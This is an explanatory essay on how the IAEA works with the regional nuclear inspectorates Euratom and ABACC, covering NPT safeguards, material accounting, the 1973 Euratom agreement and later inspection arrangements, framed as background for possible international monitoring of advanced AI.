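# Regional nuclear inspectorates under the IAEA: Euratom, ABACC and what they imply for monitoring AI

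## What the NPT requires, and what a regional inspectorate can take over

Regional nuclear inspectorates are bodies that two or more states set up to inspect nuclear activities on their own territories. Two of them work alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civil nuclear material worldwide. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) covers the member states of the European Union, and the European Commission runs its inspections. Argentina and Brazil created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in 1991 to cover both countries. Inspectors from both bodies visit plants, measure uranium and plutonium and keep accounts, and the IAEA takes some of that work into account when it plans its own inspections. If states ever set up a global body to monitor advanced AI, some may already have a regional or bilateral monitoring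 scheme, and someone will have to decide how much of that scheme's work the global body should take into account.

Both arrangements help states meet a duty under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in March 1970. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had built and exploded a device before 1 January 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article III(1) requires each of them to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, through an agreement with the IAEA (*Text of the Treaty*, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office). Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and surveillance measures that inspectors use to check that no state diverts such material to weapons. An agreement of this scope is called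 a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Because it covers only peaceful activities, a state may withdraw material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as submarine propulsion, once it has made an arrangement with the IAEA.

The NPT's requirement that inspections cover a whole country was new. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) traces inspection back to the countries that exported reactors and fuel before the IAEA existed, some of which sent their own inspectors to check that buyers used the goods peacefully. After the IAEA opened in 1957, the exporters began to hand this job over to it, but its inspectors still followed particular items rather than whole countries, starting with a Japanese research reactor in 1959. The IAEA therefore grew partly by absorbing bilateral inspection schemes,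 so the survival of a separate European scheme was less assured than it looks today.

Article III(4) requires states to conclude agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". That phrase, which came out of a dispute over Euratom's place, leaves room for regional bodies by letting states negotiate as a group. It doesn't mention regional inspectorates, and whether states negotiate alone or together, their agreement is with the IAEA and must cover what Article III(1) requires. A state that joins late must start negotiating by the day it deposits its ratification, and the agreement must take effect within eighteen months of the start of negotiations. Many governments missed the deadline. The IAEA counted 49 treaty members without an agreement in force in September 2002. El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the IAEA's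 yearly results, puts the number at three at the end of 2025.

### Inside an inspection

The standard text for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 7, the state must run its own system to account for and control nuclear material. The IAEA then verifies the system's findings and must make its own measurements and observations as part of that work.

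Before plutonium arrives at a plant that will make it into reactor fuel, for example, the state gives the IAEA the plant's design information. The IAEA uses it to divide the plant into material balance areas, which are zones where someone can measure whatever crosses the boundary and count whatever is inside. For each area, the operator keeps accounting records (every batch that came in, went out or went to waste) and operating records (tank calibrations, sampling results, estimates of error). The state uses these records to prepare reports, and it reports inventory changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happened.

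From time to time, the operator also takes a physical inventory by measuring or estimating every batch on hand. Within 30 days, the state sends a material balance report comparing the inventory with the accounting records. The example below applies the real calculation to invented figures.

| Entry for one material balance area | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Previous physical inventory | 500.0 |
| Receipts since then | +200.0 |
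| Shipments since then | −180.0 |
| Measured waste | −1.0 |
| Book inventory | 519.0 |
| New physical inventory | 518.2 |
| Material unaccounted for | 0.8 |

Material unaccounted for is book inventory minus physical inventory, here 0.8 kg. A figure above zero does not prove theft, because scales drift and powder sticks to pipes. If the combined measurement error is 1.2 kg either way, the true loss could be anything from nothing to 2 kg. If the error is only 0.3 kg, some material is missing and the operator has to explain it.

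A balance that nearly closes doesn't prove honesty either. Suppose the manager removes 8 kg and replaces it with dummy containers whose labels give the full weight. The books show 519.0 kg, the declared count shows 518.2 kg, and the material unaccounted for is still 0.8 kg. Only someone who measures those containers will find out. This is the practical reason the IAEA takes its own measurements, whether the figures come from a regional inspectorate or a national office.

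IAEA inspectors therefore compare the reports with the plant's records, check the calibration of its instruments, make their own measurements and take duplicates of the operator's samples for analysis. On routine visits they can enter only agreed strategic points in the plant. They give at least 24 hours' notice at a plutonium plant and a week at most others, though they may make some visits unannounced. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras. If a seal shows that nobody has opened a container since the last measurement, inspectors need not measure it again. A paper from the IAEA to its General Conference lists movement, radiation and power monitors as well as optical ones. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly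 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

The technical result of the IAEA's verification is a statement, for each material balance area, of the amount of material unaccounted for over the period, with the limits of accuracy. The IAEA also tells the state its conclusions. If it finds that it cannot verify that no material has been diverted, its Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees it, may take the matter to the UN Security Council.

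The savings from regional bodies come from how many inspectors visit and how often. Inspection is measured in person-days, each of which is one inspector with access to a facility for up to eight hours in a day. The IAEA standard text allows at most 50 person-days a year for a reactor. For a plant that handles plutonium, the annual limit is 30 × √E person-days or 450, whichever is higher, where E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput of plutonium in kilograms, whichever is larger. The plant in the table, with about 520 kg, therefore has a limit of roughly 680 person-days a year.

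Actual inspection effort can be lower, depending partly on the quality of the state's own accounting system. The IAEA considers how promptly the state reports, how well the reports agree with the agency's own measurements and how independent the plant's operators are of the office that checks them. It must also make full use of the state's system and avoid unnecessary duplication. Any state with a comprehensive agreement can therefore qualify for somewhat less inspection by keeping good accounts. A regional inspectorate can argue for a larger reduction because it can send inspectors from a neighbouring country, whereas a national office checks only its own country's plants. That argument is weaker where the neighbours share an interest in appearing compliant.

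### Material that nobody declared

The safeguards described so far apply to material that a state has declared. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but was building a secret weapons programme beside the facilities that inspectors visited. In its 2002 booklet, the IAEA cites the discovery of that programme, and later events in North Korea, as the reason for the model Additional Protocol, which its Board approved in May 1997. A state that brings an Additional Protocol into force must declare far more about its nuclear fuel cycle, including activities where no nuclear material is present. It must also let inspectors into any place on a nuclear site, and into other locations where nuclear material may be present or fuel-cycle work could be taking place. Inspectors can take samples there to look for traces of unreported work.

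The protocol changes what the IAEA can conclude at the end of a year. Without one, the IAEA can find only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. With one in force, it can reach the "broader conclusion" that *all* nuclear material did, provided a longer evaluation finds no sign of undeclared material or activities. The IAEA drew this conclusion for only nine states for 2001. For 2025, El Balad reports, it did so for 75 of the 138 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force. The IAEA was still evaluating the other 63, so they received the narrower finding, as did 32 states with no protocol.

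A state must also earn the finding again each year. Rasheed (2026) reports in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* that the United Arab Emirates received it for the fourth year. Ukraine did not receive it for 2025 because inspectors could not verify some declared material in wartime, which a June 2026 statement from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, attributes to conditions outside Ukraine's control. For Iran, the IAEA could not reach even the narrower finding on material at several declared facilities, and another EEAS statement blames Iran's lack of cooperation. In both cases, the conclusion depended on whether inspectors could get to the material, not on how much anyone trusted the government's accounting records.

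The IAEA can put states with the broader conclusion under integrated safeguards, which combine the older accounting checks with the newer access rights to avoid duplicating work. Regional bookkeeping, however good, mainly supports the narrower finding, because it can show that the plutonium in the accounts is in the store but not that the state has no other store.

### Delegation, auditing and sharing the work

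A global body that wants to use a regional inspectorate's work has three options, and people often run them together.

Delegation means that the regional finding replaces the global one. If Euratom reported that the fuel plant's material balance had closed, the IAEA would record the plant as clear without sending inspectors. This option saves the most inspection effort but gives outsiders the least assurance, because they would rely entirely on a body that belongs to the states under inspection.

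Auditing means that the regional inspectorate does the first round of checks and the global body tests the results. The global body might re-measure some items, go through the working papers or watch the regional inspectors at work. Testing only a fraction of the items can be effective. Suppose a store holds 200 containers, ten of them are dummies, and the regional inspectorate has passed them all. If the IAEA picks 20 at random and measures them properly, it has about a 66% chance of finding at least one dummy. If it picks 40, the chance is about 90%. These figures hold only if the IAEA makes the random choice itself, nobody can swap containers afterwards, and the IAEA has reason to trust the instruments.

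When the two bodies share the work, their inspectors inspect together and divide the tasks, but each body draws its own conclusion. For example, they might select containers and take samples together, then analyse the samples separately. This saves less than delegation, but operators lose less time and the two sets of results can be compared.

Delegation differs from the other two in whether the IAEA reaches an independent conclusion, meaning a finding based on evidence it has measured or authenticated itself. Authentication is harder to judge from outside than measurement. A reading from a Euratom instrument is independent evidence only if the IAEA has satisfied itself that the instrument is sound and that nobody has altered the data.

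The agreement with Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon members combines auditing with shared work. The key article of the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973) repeats paragraph 7 of the standard text almost word for word, but replaces the state's system with Euratom's. The IAEA verifies Euratom's findings and must still make independent measurements and observations. A protocol to the agreement, separate from the Additional Protocol, gives the details. IAEA inspectors are to work by observing Euratom's inspectors whenever that is enough to achieve the purpose of the inspection. They may do more if the two sides have agreed to it in advance, or if they find it essential and urgent and could not have foreseen the need. Euratom sends the IAEA a list of the items due for inspection beforehand, so that the IAEA can choose on statistical grounds which visits to attend. The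 two normally draw their samples together, from the same randomly selected batches.

Euratom takes over some jobs entirely that a national office would otherwise do. It collects the operators' reports, keeps central accounts, analyses them and reports changes to the IAEA each month. The IAEA must also take Euratom's inspections into account when it sets its own. The two agree on an estimate of inspection effort for each plant, which serves as a ceiling in normal conditions. The ceiling holds only as long as Euratom keeps up its reports and its own inspections there.

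For these reasons, it is imprecise to call Euratom or ABACC a substitute for the IAEA. ABACC's 1991 agreement also keeps IAEA inspection. A regional inspectorate can stand in for a national accounting office, and its visits can reduce the days IAEA inspectors spend in a plant, but the IAEA still makes the finding on diversion. Under the 1973 agreement, the IAEA's Board must give Euratom or the state concerned every reasonable chance to offer reassurance before it acts on a failure to verify, but it does not need Euratom's consent to act.

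## How Euratom won a place in NPT inspection, 1958–1973

Euratom's special terms under the NPT date from a concession the United States made to it ten years before the treaty. In the 1950s the United States supplied research reactors and enriched uranium to many countries, on condition that American inspectors could visit to check that the buyers used them peacefully. Euratom began in January 1958 with six members: Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany. It also wanted American reactors and fuel, and the US government dropped the condition for it. Euratom would inspect its own members, and the Americans would check only that its system worked, using scientific methods that both sides had approved.

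Sterling Cole, an American and the IAEA's first Director General, fought the decision and wrote to President Eisenhower about it in May 1958. He argued that letting Euratom inspect itself undermined the IAEA's purpose and set a precedent that nobody could contain, because other regions would demand the same, starting perhaps with a "Latinatom". He also complained, according to Ozga's *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (2001), that Washington now sorted countries into those it trusted, those it trusted more and those it did not trust at all.

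Cole lost because the US government wanted western Europe to integrate and American companies wanted to sell reactors there. US officials also thought Euratom offered the best chance of getting safeguards over the region soon, which was reasonable in 1958, when the IAEA had not yet inspected a reactor. According to Ozga, the Europeans had helped their case by borrowing many of Euratom's control rules from American practice so that Washington would find them strict.

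The 1958 bargain involved only a supplier and its customer. Once the superpowers began negotiating the NPT in 1965, the Soviet Union also had a say in whether Euratom's assurances were sufficient.

### What Moscow, Bonn and Rome wanted

After the United States gave up a plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, Moscow's main aim in the negotiation was to have the IAEA verify that West Germany remained without nuclear weapons. Goldschmidt, a French nuclear official who chaired the IAEA's Board, makes this judgement in *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*. The Soviets were willing to open their Warsaw Pact allies to IAEA inspection if West Germany opened too. They refused on principle to give any weight to a regional body's safeguards, especially Euratom's, because they thought Euratom would let the Germans inspect themselves to some extent.

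The non-nuclear members of Euratom began by asking for the opposite, which is delegation in the terms used above. They wanted the world to treat Euratom's safeguards as equal to the IAEA's, so that the IAEA would not need to inspect them at all. The first American draft treaty, of August 1965, moved towards their position by asking parties to help bring about IAEA "or equivalent international safeguards". The US negotiator George Bunn later recalled that the draft was vague because the United States could not get its allies to agree on anything firmer. His *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006) describes Belgium and the Netherlands as supportive and West Germany and Italy as opposed.

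Bonn and Rome had several reasons, and not all of them were about inspection:

- IAEA inspectors might be Soviet nationals, and any outside inspector might carry off industrial secrets.
- France counted as a nuclear-weapon state and would face no IAEA inspectors, so its nuclear industry would have an advantage over theirs. Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, told the Americans that "double controls" on his country would be unacceptable discrimination.
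- If IAEA inspection made Euratom pointless and Euratom broke up, France would escape control altogether. An Italian official told the Americans that he believed the Soviets were out to destroy the European Community.
- Neither government was sure that it wanted to give up the right to nuclear weapons for good.

It is hard to say how much weight the last reason carried, but it makes the others harder to take at face value. According to a declassified history released by the U.S. Department of State, two senior West German officials reportedly urged Chancellor Kiesinger in October 1967 to sink the treaty, arguing that France would escape safeguards if Euratom were weakened. Brandt persuaded Kiesinger to take a milder line. Some people in Bonn, then, probably defended Euratom partly because it was also a respectable way to oppose the treaty.

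The Soviet Union weakened its own case by refusing to let anybody inspect its civil plants, while the United States and Britain had offered to open theirs. An American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that a country refusing all controls was in a poor position to insist on IAEA safeguards for others.

### The bookkeeper and the auditor

The deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency came up with the idea that eventually broke the deadlock. He compared Euratom's inspectors to a company's own bookkeepers, who work there day to day. The IAEA's inspectors would be like outside accountants, who periodically check the bookkeepers' work and satisfy themselves that the system is adequate. Bunn writes that when the Americans presented this idea to experts from the Euratom countries, some were interested, others opposed it, and the West German and Italian governments did not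 change their positions.

Under the comparison with auditing, Euratom would keep its job and the IAEA would come into the plants. But this left open the hardest question of how much the IAEA would check. Some auditors only check the ledgers, while others also count the stock in the warehouse. In September 1967 the European Commission took the position that the IAEA could have no more power to verify Euratom's system than the United States had over the fuel it supplied. American arms control officials saw virtually no chance of agreement on that basis. The Americans told their allies that they expected something between fully duplicating Euratom's work and a mere "paper inspection" of its records.

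The comparison also misleads in one respect. A company's owners usually want the auditor to catch a dishonest bookkeeper, because it is their money. In the Soviet view, the suspects were the owners, because West Germany was one of the governments to which Euratom belonged. An auditor who answers only to the owners is of little use then. Moscow valued the IAEA because it also answered to the treaty's other members, so the auditor's independence mattered more than it would in an ordinary company.

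### "Together with other States"

Euratom's legal position helped it more than any comparison did. At a meeting in August 1967 William Foster, the head of the US delegation, pointed out to the Soviets that Euratom, not its member states, owned the nuclear material in civil use on their territory. Euratom also owned four plants, which officials of the host countries could not inspect without its consent. The member states could not promise the IAEA access they did not control, so Moscow needed an agreement with Euratom if it wanted this material under safeguards, however little it liked the organisation.

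Soviet and American diplomats below the rank of ambassador worked out the wording in informal talks in Geneva. Roland Timerbaev of the Soviet delegation suggested that countries might accept IAEA safeguards "either individually or together with other states". Euratom's members could then make a joint agreement in which the IAEA oversaw Euratom's inspectors, and the treaty would not have to mention Euratom. Neither team had permission to go this far. Bunn, who led the American pair, says the Americans therefore reported the text to Washington as a Soviet draft, while the Soviets reported it to Moscow as an American one. Foster privately told the Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, the truth.

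Bunn was writing almost forty years later about his own success, though he says he relied more on declassified cables than on memory. The official record fits his account. The U.S. Department of State's history describes the text as a Soviet compromise, offered on 1 September 1967, and also shows that American and Soviet delegates had discussed the key phrase beforehand.

The allies disliked the draft. The West German ambassador to NATO objected that Euratom was a supranational body rather than a group of "States", so the draft's wording might not cover it. The Italians saw the deadline as a "guillotine" because IAEA safeguards would apply automatically if Euratom and the IAEA failed to agree within about two years. Both wanted the treaty to state that the IAEA would verify Euratom's system rather than impose its own. When the Americans raised such points, the Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin,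 warned that any attempt to bring Euratom into the text would endanger the whole project. Britain's representative thought the ambiguity might even help, since Moscow could leave unchallenged an interpretation that it could never accept as treaty language.

On 5 October, Robert Schaetzel told the European Commission that Washington had decided to work from the Soviet text because it would let Euratom's members negotiate collectively and would allow a satisfactory form of verification (Schaetzel 1967, *Aide-Memoire to Commissioner Martino by Robert Schaetzel*). Later that month, the five non-nuclear members agreed on their own principles. They wanted safeguards to follow nuclear material rather than plants, and to rest on an agreement between Euratom and the IAEA under which the IAEA would verify Euratom's safeguards. They also wanted fuel supplies to continue until that agreement was in place,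 and no deadline that would weaken Euratom's position in the talks.

The Americans took these principles into account in a revised draft of 2 November. The Soviet text had required each state to accept "International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards", but the new draft left the content of the safeguards to an agreement that each state, or group of states, would negotiate with the IAEA. Roshchin immediately objected that nobody could know what kind of safeguards would come out of such negotiations. He was right, and that uncertainty was why the Europeans could accept the draft. The treaty would require an agreement and specify the material it must cover, but leave the division of labour to be negotiated later.

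Moscow accepted the sentence in January 1968, after holding out for about two months. American diplomats guessed that the Soviets wanted the treaty and had come to see delay as a danger to it. When the two governments presented the text in Geneva on 18 January, the American delegate read out an interpretation that the Soviets had seen in advance. It contained three principles: all parties must be able to have confidence in the safeguards; an international organisation could make an agreement with the IAEA on its members' behalf; and the IAEA should make appropriate use of existing records and safeguards, "provided that" it could satisfy itself that nobody was diverting material. The third principle turned the auditor comparison into a rule, and its proviso preserved the Soviet demand.

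### Holding back ratification

The text of the NPT gave Euratom very little. Euratom's members won more by signing the treaty but not ratifying it until they had negotiated with the IAEA. Because signing did not bind them, they could refuse to join if they disliked the result.

The Americans had seen this possibility as early as September 1967, when Foster noted that the Euratom states could begin talks whenever they wished and hold back ratification if the talks "became sticky". The European Commission would have preferred a formal reservation to Article III, but the Americans argued that other countries would copy it and the Soviets would probably reject it. Instead, when the members signed, they stated that the safeguards agreement would have to leave their rights and obligations under the Euratom treaty intact. Delaying ratification also let them avoid the guillotine deadline. Article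 III(4) starts the clock for a late joiner no later than the day it deposits its ratification, so a country that has not ratified can negotiate for as long as it likes.

The pressure worked because Moscow had wanted West Germany in the NPT above all, and the treaty took effect in March 1970 without West Germany or the other four. American officials believed that the Soviets would not complete their own ratification before West Germany did, but the Soviets did not wait. Bunn adds that Euratom's members used the same leverage while the IAEA was drafting INFCIRC/153, its standard text for safeguards agreements. If so, they helped soften the terms that apply to every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

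Euratom also risked losing its fuel supply. It depended on American fuel under a contract running to 1995, and the NPT forbids its parties to supply nuclear fuel to non-nuclear-weapon states unless the required safeguards apply. Belgium asked what would happen if the talks with the IAEA failed. Britain answered that supplies could continue while a country was still negotiating in good faith. The United States called failure a "largely theoretical possibility" and avoided an unconditional promise. Euratom could therefore delay, but walking away would have been a considerable risk.

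France created a different difficulty because it had no intention of signing the NPT, but Euratom needed its consent to negotiate with the IAEA. France argued that an agreement would bring Euratom's inspections under the IAEA's influence, and that Euratom inspectors would carry that influence into French plants even though France had no obligations to the IAEA. It therefore demanded exemption from Euratom inspection before it would let the talks begin. West Germany at first refused, fearing the effect on European integration, but gave way because a quarrel with France seemed worse. It had warned for years that IAEA inspection would release France from control, yet it accepted that outcome to get the negotiations started. Ozga notes that Euratom's system eventually covered all its members' civil programmes, including France's.

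By early 1972 the Europeans appeared to be winning. CIA's *IAEA-EURATOM* (1972), an intelligence bulletin dated 22 February, reported that the IAEA's staff had offered to accept essentially the Euratom position, under which IAEA inspectors would routinely verify Euratom's records and not inspect the plants. West German industrialists had pressed hardest for this because they feared falling behind French competitors. The bulletin is a second-hand summary written on the morning of a negotiating round, and the agreement the parties signed on 5 April 1973 gives the IAEA more than the bulletin describes. West Germany, by then anxious to improve relations with the Soviet bloc, was under pressure from both superpowers to finish the negotiations.

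### The 1973 agreement, clause by clause

The main part of the agreement follows INFCIRC/153 closely, and the protocol on cooperation between the two inspectorates has the same legal force. Much of the text addresses specific fears from the 1960s.

| Demand or fear | Who raised it | Answer in the 1973 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA inspectors must enter Euratom countries | Soviet Union | The IAEA inspects and makes independent measurements (Articles 3 and 70–75) |
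| Euratom must be a party to the agreement | The five non-nuclear members | Euratom signs beside its member states |
| Inspectors might be Soviet nationals | West Germany, Italy | Euratom and the states must consent to each inspector; the Board takes up repeated refusals (Article 9) |
| Inspectors might take industrial secrets | West Germany, Japan | The IAEA may have to study sensitive designs on Euratom's premises (Article 8) |
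| Plants would face double controls | West Germany | The IAEA works by observing Euratom's inspectors where it can (Protocol, Article 14) |

Article 2 gives the IAEA the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in peaceful use in the member states, and none of its terms depend on Euratom. Article 3 commits Euratom to cooperate with the IAEA. It also requires the IAEA to verify Euratom's findings through independent measurements and observations, and to take "due account of the effectiveness" of Euratom's system.

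That last clause requires the IAEA to give Euratom credit for being effective, not for existing or being regional. Under Article 81, the tests of effectiveness are the same as for a national office. Two of them, the consistency of the reports and the accuracy of the figures for material unaccounted for, use the IAEA's own results, so the IAEA has to do some checking before it can decide how much to leave out.

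The protocol expresses this in inspector days. Article 11 gives Euratom credit for its own inspections, and Article 13 makes the agreed estimate for each plant a maximum, on five conditions. The information about Euratom's safeguards must still be valid, and so must the information about the plants. Euratom must keep sending its reports and carry out the inspections it promised for that plant, and both sides must follow the arrangements for coordinating their visits.

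The plutonium plant in the earlier example had a legal limit of about 680 person-days a year. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the two bodies agree on 200 days for the IAEA because Euratom will provide 300. The IAEA may then plan no more than 200 in normal conditions. If Euratom runs short of staff and provides only 150, the last condition is not met and the 200-day ceiling no longer has a basis, but the 680-day limit still applies.

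Under Article 14, the IAEA's inspectors spend their inspection days accompanying Euratom's inspectors. They attend only some of Euratom's inspections, and as a rule they observe.

That rule, even with its exceptions for planned and urgent work, is in tension with Article 3, which requires both observation and independent measurement. An inspector who watches a colleague weigh a container has not measured it independently unless the inspector has some way of knowing that the scale is accurate. Yet Article 14 makes observation the normal way to carry out the same clauses that contain the right to measure. Neither article states how much the IAEA must measure for itself. The parties left that to the detailed arrangements for each type of plant, so the published text alone does not show whether Euratom had won a light audit or a demanding one. That became clear only through years of disagreement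 in practice after inspections began in 1977.

Under Article 21, when IAEA inspectors have attended a Euratom inspection, Euratom sends the IAEA its working papers, which are the raw notes and figures. For all its other inspections under the agreement, it sends only a report. An auditor free to choose would probably want the working papers for the inspections it had missed, or for all of them.

Under Article 25, disputes about these arrangements go to a Liaison Committee of IAEA and Euratom representatives. The committee meets at least once a year to review the coordination, including the agreed estimates, and more often at a lower level to discuss individual plants. If the IAEA thinks Euratom has not met the conditions of Article 13, the committee meets as soon as possible. It can propose changes, such as a higher estimate, but it cannot impose them.

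The committee does not have the final say on diversion, though. In urgent cases, Article 18 of the published agreement lets the IAEA's Board go outside the committee and call on Euratom or a state to act without delay, even during a dispute. The IAEA can also make special inspections beyond the routine ceiling if it finds Euratom's information inadequate, although it needs Euratom's agreement to visit additional places. An arbitration panel can settle most disputes over the agreement, but not one over a Board finding that it cannot rule out diversion.

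Goldschmidt concluded that the Soviets conceded only that Euratom's safeguards counted as equivalent to the national systems that the IAEA verifies in other countries. That is accurate for the main part of the agreement but understates what Euratom gained in the protocol. The protocol gave it three things that INFCIRC/153 did not promise to any national office: joint planning, a conditional ceiling and a presumption that the IAEA would watch before it measured.

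### Was it self-inspection?

Euratom's defenders answered the charge of self-inspection by arguing that a supranational body is not a state inspecting itself, and on paper they had a strong case. As Ozga describes the system, Euratom's officials deal directly with plant operators rather than through governments. They set the safeguards rules for each plant by regulation, whereas the IAEA has to negotiate its own. Euratom's inspectors have a right of access to all places, data and persons, and the European Court of Justice can enforce an inspection. If an operator breaks the rules, Euratom can issue a warning, withdraw benefits, take over the plant's operation or remove the nuclear material. The IAEA had no comparable sanctions against companies.

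The members also had reasons to watch one another. France had supported Euratom partly because it feared that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons, and a Dutch or French inspector had no obvious motive to help a German plant hide plutonium. The phrase "self-inspection" was therefore unfair when the concern was a single member cheating without the others' knowledge.

The criticism was less unfair when applied to decisions the members took together. The proposed NATO nuclear force, which Washington abandoned only at the end of 1966, would have given West Germany a share in nuclear weapons with its allies' approval, and an inspectorate run by those allies could hardly have reassured Moscow about that. The French exemption supports the same point, because when one powerful member objected to inspection, the others gave it up for the sake of good relations. A regional inspectorate gives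 outsiders some protection against a rogue member, but little against members who agree to overlook something.

Euratom's worst failure in these years was losing track of about 200 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate. In November 1968 a cargo ship, the *Scheersberg A*, left Antwerp carrying the uranium in drums marked "Plumbat", a name that suggests lead. A West German chemical company had bought it from a Belgian supplier, and the declared destination was a firm in Italy. The cargo never arrived. Journalists who later reconstructed the case concluded that the crew had transferred it at sea to an Israeli ship, for use in Israel's nuclear programme. Euratom discovered the loss long after the ship had left, and the public did not hear of it until 1977.

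The case counts against the claim that Euratom's controls made any others unnecessary. The buyer seems to have exploited Belgium and Italy's membership of the same system to make the voyage look like a delivery inside the Community rather than an export. Euratom had no sanction it could use against a buyer who had already got away with the goods. The long silence is the strongest support for the charge of self-inspection, since a body answerable mainly to its members had little reason to publicise an embarrassment they shared. Press reports in 1977 alleged that West German officials had connived at the sale, which would make the charge much more serious, but nobody has proved it.

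IAEA inspectors might not have stopped the ship either. Ore concentrate is generally not pure enough for full safeguards under the 1973 agreement. For less refined uranium, Article 34 requires Euratom to tell the IAEA only about imports and about exports to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the agreement, and on paper this cargo was moving from one party to another. Euratom's own rules covered earlier stages, back to the mining of ore. So the affair shows that Euratom followed up poorly in an area the IAEA scarcely covered.

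The agreement did change what Euratom must disclose. Article 68 obliges it to send the IAEA a special report without delay if it has reason to believe that safeguarded material, such as enriched uranium, has gone missing in more than the agreed amounts. In 1968 Euratom had no such duty to anyone outside the Community.

### Japan asks for the same

Japan's nuclear industry disliked the IAEA's existing rules, and in September 1967 the Japanese ambassador in Geneva complained to both superpowers that the Soviet draft would freeze those rules and open every plant to inspection. Japan had a better argument once Euratom began to negotiate its own terms. According to the CIA bulletin of February 1972, Japan wanted safeguards no more onerous than Euratom's and had made this a condition of ratifying the NPT, just as the Europeans were using ratification to bargain for their terms.

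Japan's demand for the same terms as Euratom put the IAEA in a difficult position. Euratom had been able to reply that its inspectors did not belong to the state under inspection. Japan could not, because it had no regional partners and its inspectors were Japanese government officials checking plants in Japan. If the IAEA agreed, it would be admitting that Euratom had not earned those terms by being regional, but if it refused, it risked keeping one of the world's most advanced nuclear industries outside the treaty.

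Japan got most of what it wanted. It ratified the NPT in 1976, and its 1977 safeguards agreement came with a protocol modelled on Euratom's, under which the IAEA coordinates its inspections with those of Japan's national system. Japan also obtained an assurance that it would be treated no less favourably than others, provided its system reached a comparable level of independence and technical effectiveness. Cole had predicted in 1958 that other regions would want what Euratom had. Japan, a single country, was the first to obtain it, and Argentina and Brazil secured their own equal-treatment clause in 1991.

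## Euratom and IAEA inspectors at work since 1977

The 1973 agreement took effect in February 1977 without settling how much the IAEA would measure itself. Over the following years the two inspectorates worked out two arrangements, which they used depending on the type of plant. Under the "observation regime", Euratom inspectors did the checks while IAEA inspectors watched, as planned in the protocol. Under the "joint team" arrangement, the two groups did the checks together. Both arrangements got the IAEA into the plants, as the Soviet Union had wanted, but they also produced the double controls that West Germany had tried to avoid.

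### Two inspectorates in one plant

The IAEA saves little labour by having its inspectors observe Euratom's inspectors instead of taking measurements themselves. If a Euratom inspector spends a day weighing containers, the IAEA inspector who watches also spends a day, and the IAEA counts a full person-day whether or not its inspector did the weighing.

Plants that make reactor fuel took up 60% of the two bodies' inspection effort under the agreement, according to *Safeguards in the European Union*, a 1995 article by Thorstensen and Chitumbo, both managers in the IAEA's safeguards department. The article, written after the arrangements had changed, counts only seven such plants, against 46 light-water power reactors. Two of the plants made mixed-oxide fuel, which blends plutonium with uranium, and the IAEA was spending about 650 person-days a year at one and 400 at the other under the joint-team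 arrangement. A third plant, which made ordinary uranium fuel, took 450 under the observation regime. That averages more than one IAEA inspector on site every day of the year, at a plant whose uranium would need much further enrichment before anyone could use it in a weapon. The article calls these extreme cases.

The IAEA and Euratom also duplicated laboratory work. The IAEA took more than 300 samples for analysis in Euratom countries in 1990. Thorstensen and Chitumbo assume that Euratom took at least as many, which would make 600, about twice as many as needed. The two bodies also trained their inspectors separately and were developing different video surveillance systems for the same purpose.

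A joint review in 1991 found that all this went far beyond what the IAEA did in countries outside Euratom. The Community's members had negotiated for lighter inspection than other countries but were inspected more heavily. The ceiling in the protocol did little to prevent this, because it limited the IAEA only to whatever estimate the two bodies had agreed for each plant. Inspections seem to have been heavier partly because IAEA inspectors were following Euratom's timetable. One later cutback was to visit small plants only as often as the IAEA's own criteria required, which implies that inspectors had been going more often.

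### The New Partnership Approach

In September 1991 the senior level of the Liaison Committee, the joint body created by the protocol, set up a working group to find a better method. The following April, the group recommended abandoning both arrangements. On 28 April 1992 Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, and António Cardoso e Cunha, the European Commissioner responsible for Euratom, signed the New Partnership Approach in Brussels.

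Euratom and the IAEA first agree on how to safeguard each type of plant, including the procedures, the instruments and the number of visits. A light-water reactor that uses no plutonium fuel gets one inspection a year to verify the physical inventory and three shorter ones at quarterly intervals, with extra visits when spent fuel leaves the site. The quarterly visits limit how long a removal of material could go unnoticed. A plant making low-enriched uranium fuel gets one inventory inspection and at most five routine visits in between, provided that these meet the IAEA's requirements.

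During an inspection, Euratom and the IAEA follow the rule "one job, one person". If a container needs weighing, one inspector weighs it and both bodies use the result. Each body may therefore rely on the other's measurement, so the rule comes with quality control measures that are supposed to let each reach its own conclusion.

Repeating a small sample of measurements is more likely to reveal faulty equipment than a dishonest inspector. Suppose a Euratom inspector measures 100 fuel assemblies, and an IAEA inspector then picks ten at random and measures them again. If Euratom's instrument reads 3% too high, the ten comparisons will probably reveal it, because every reading is off. But if the Euratom inspector has knowingly passed two dummies, the ten repeats have only about a 19% chance of including at least one. If the IAEA were worried about collusion, it would have to repeat many more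 measurements, which would reduce the saving.

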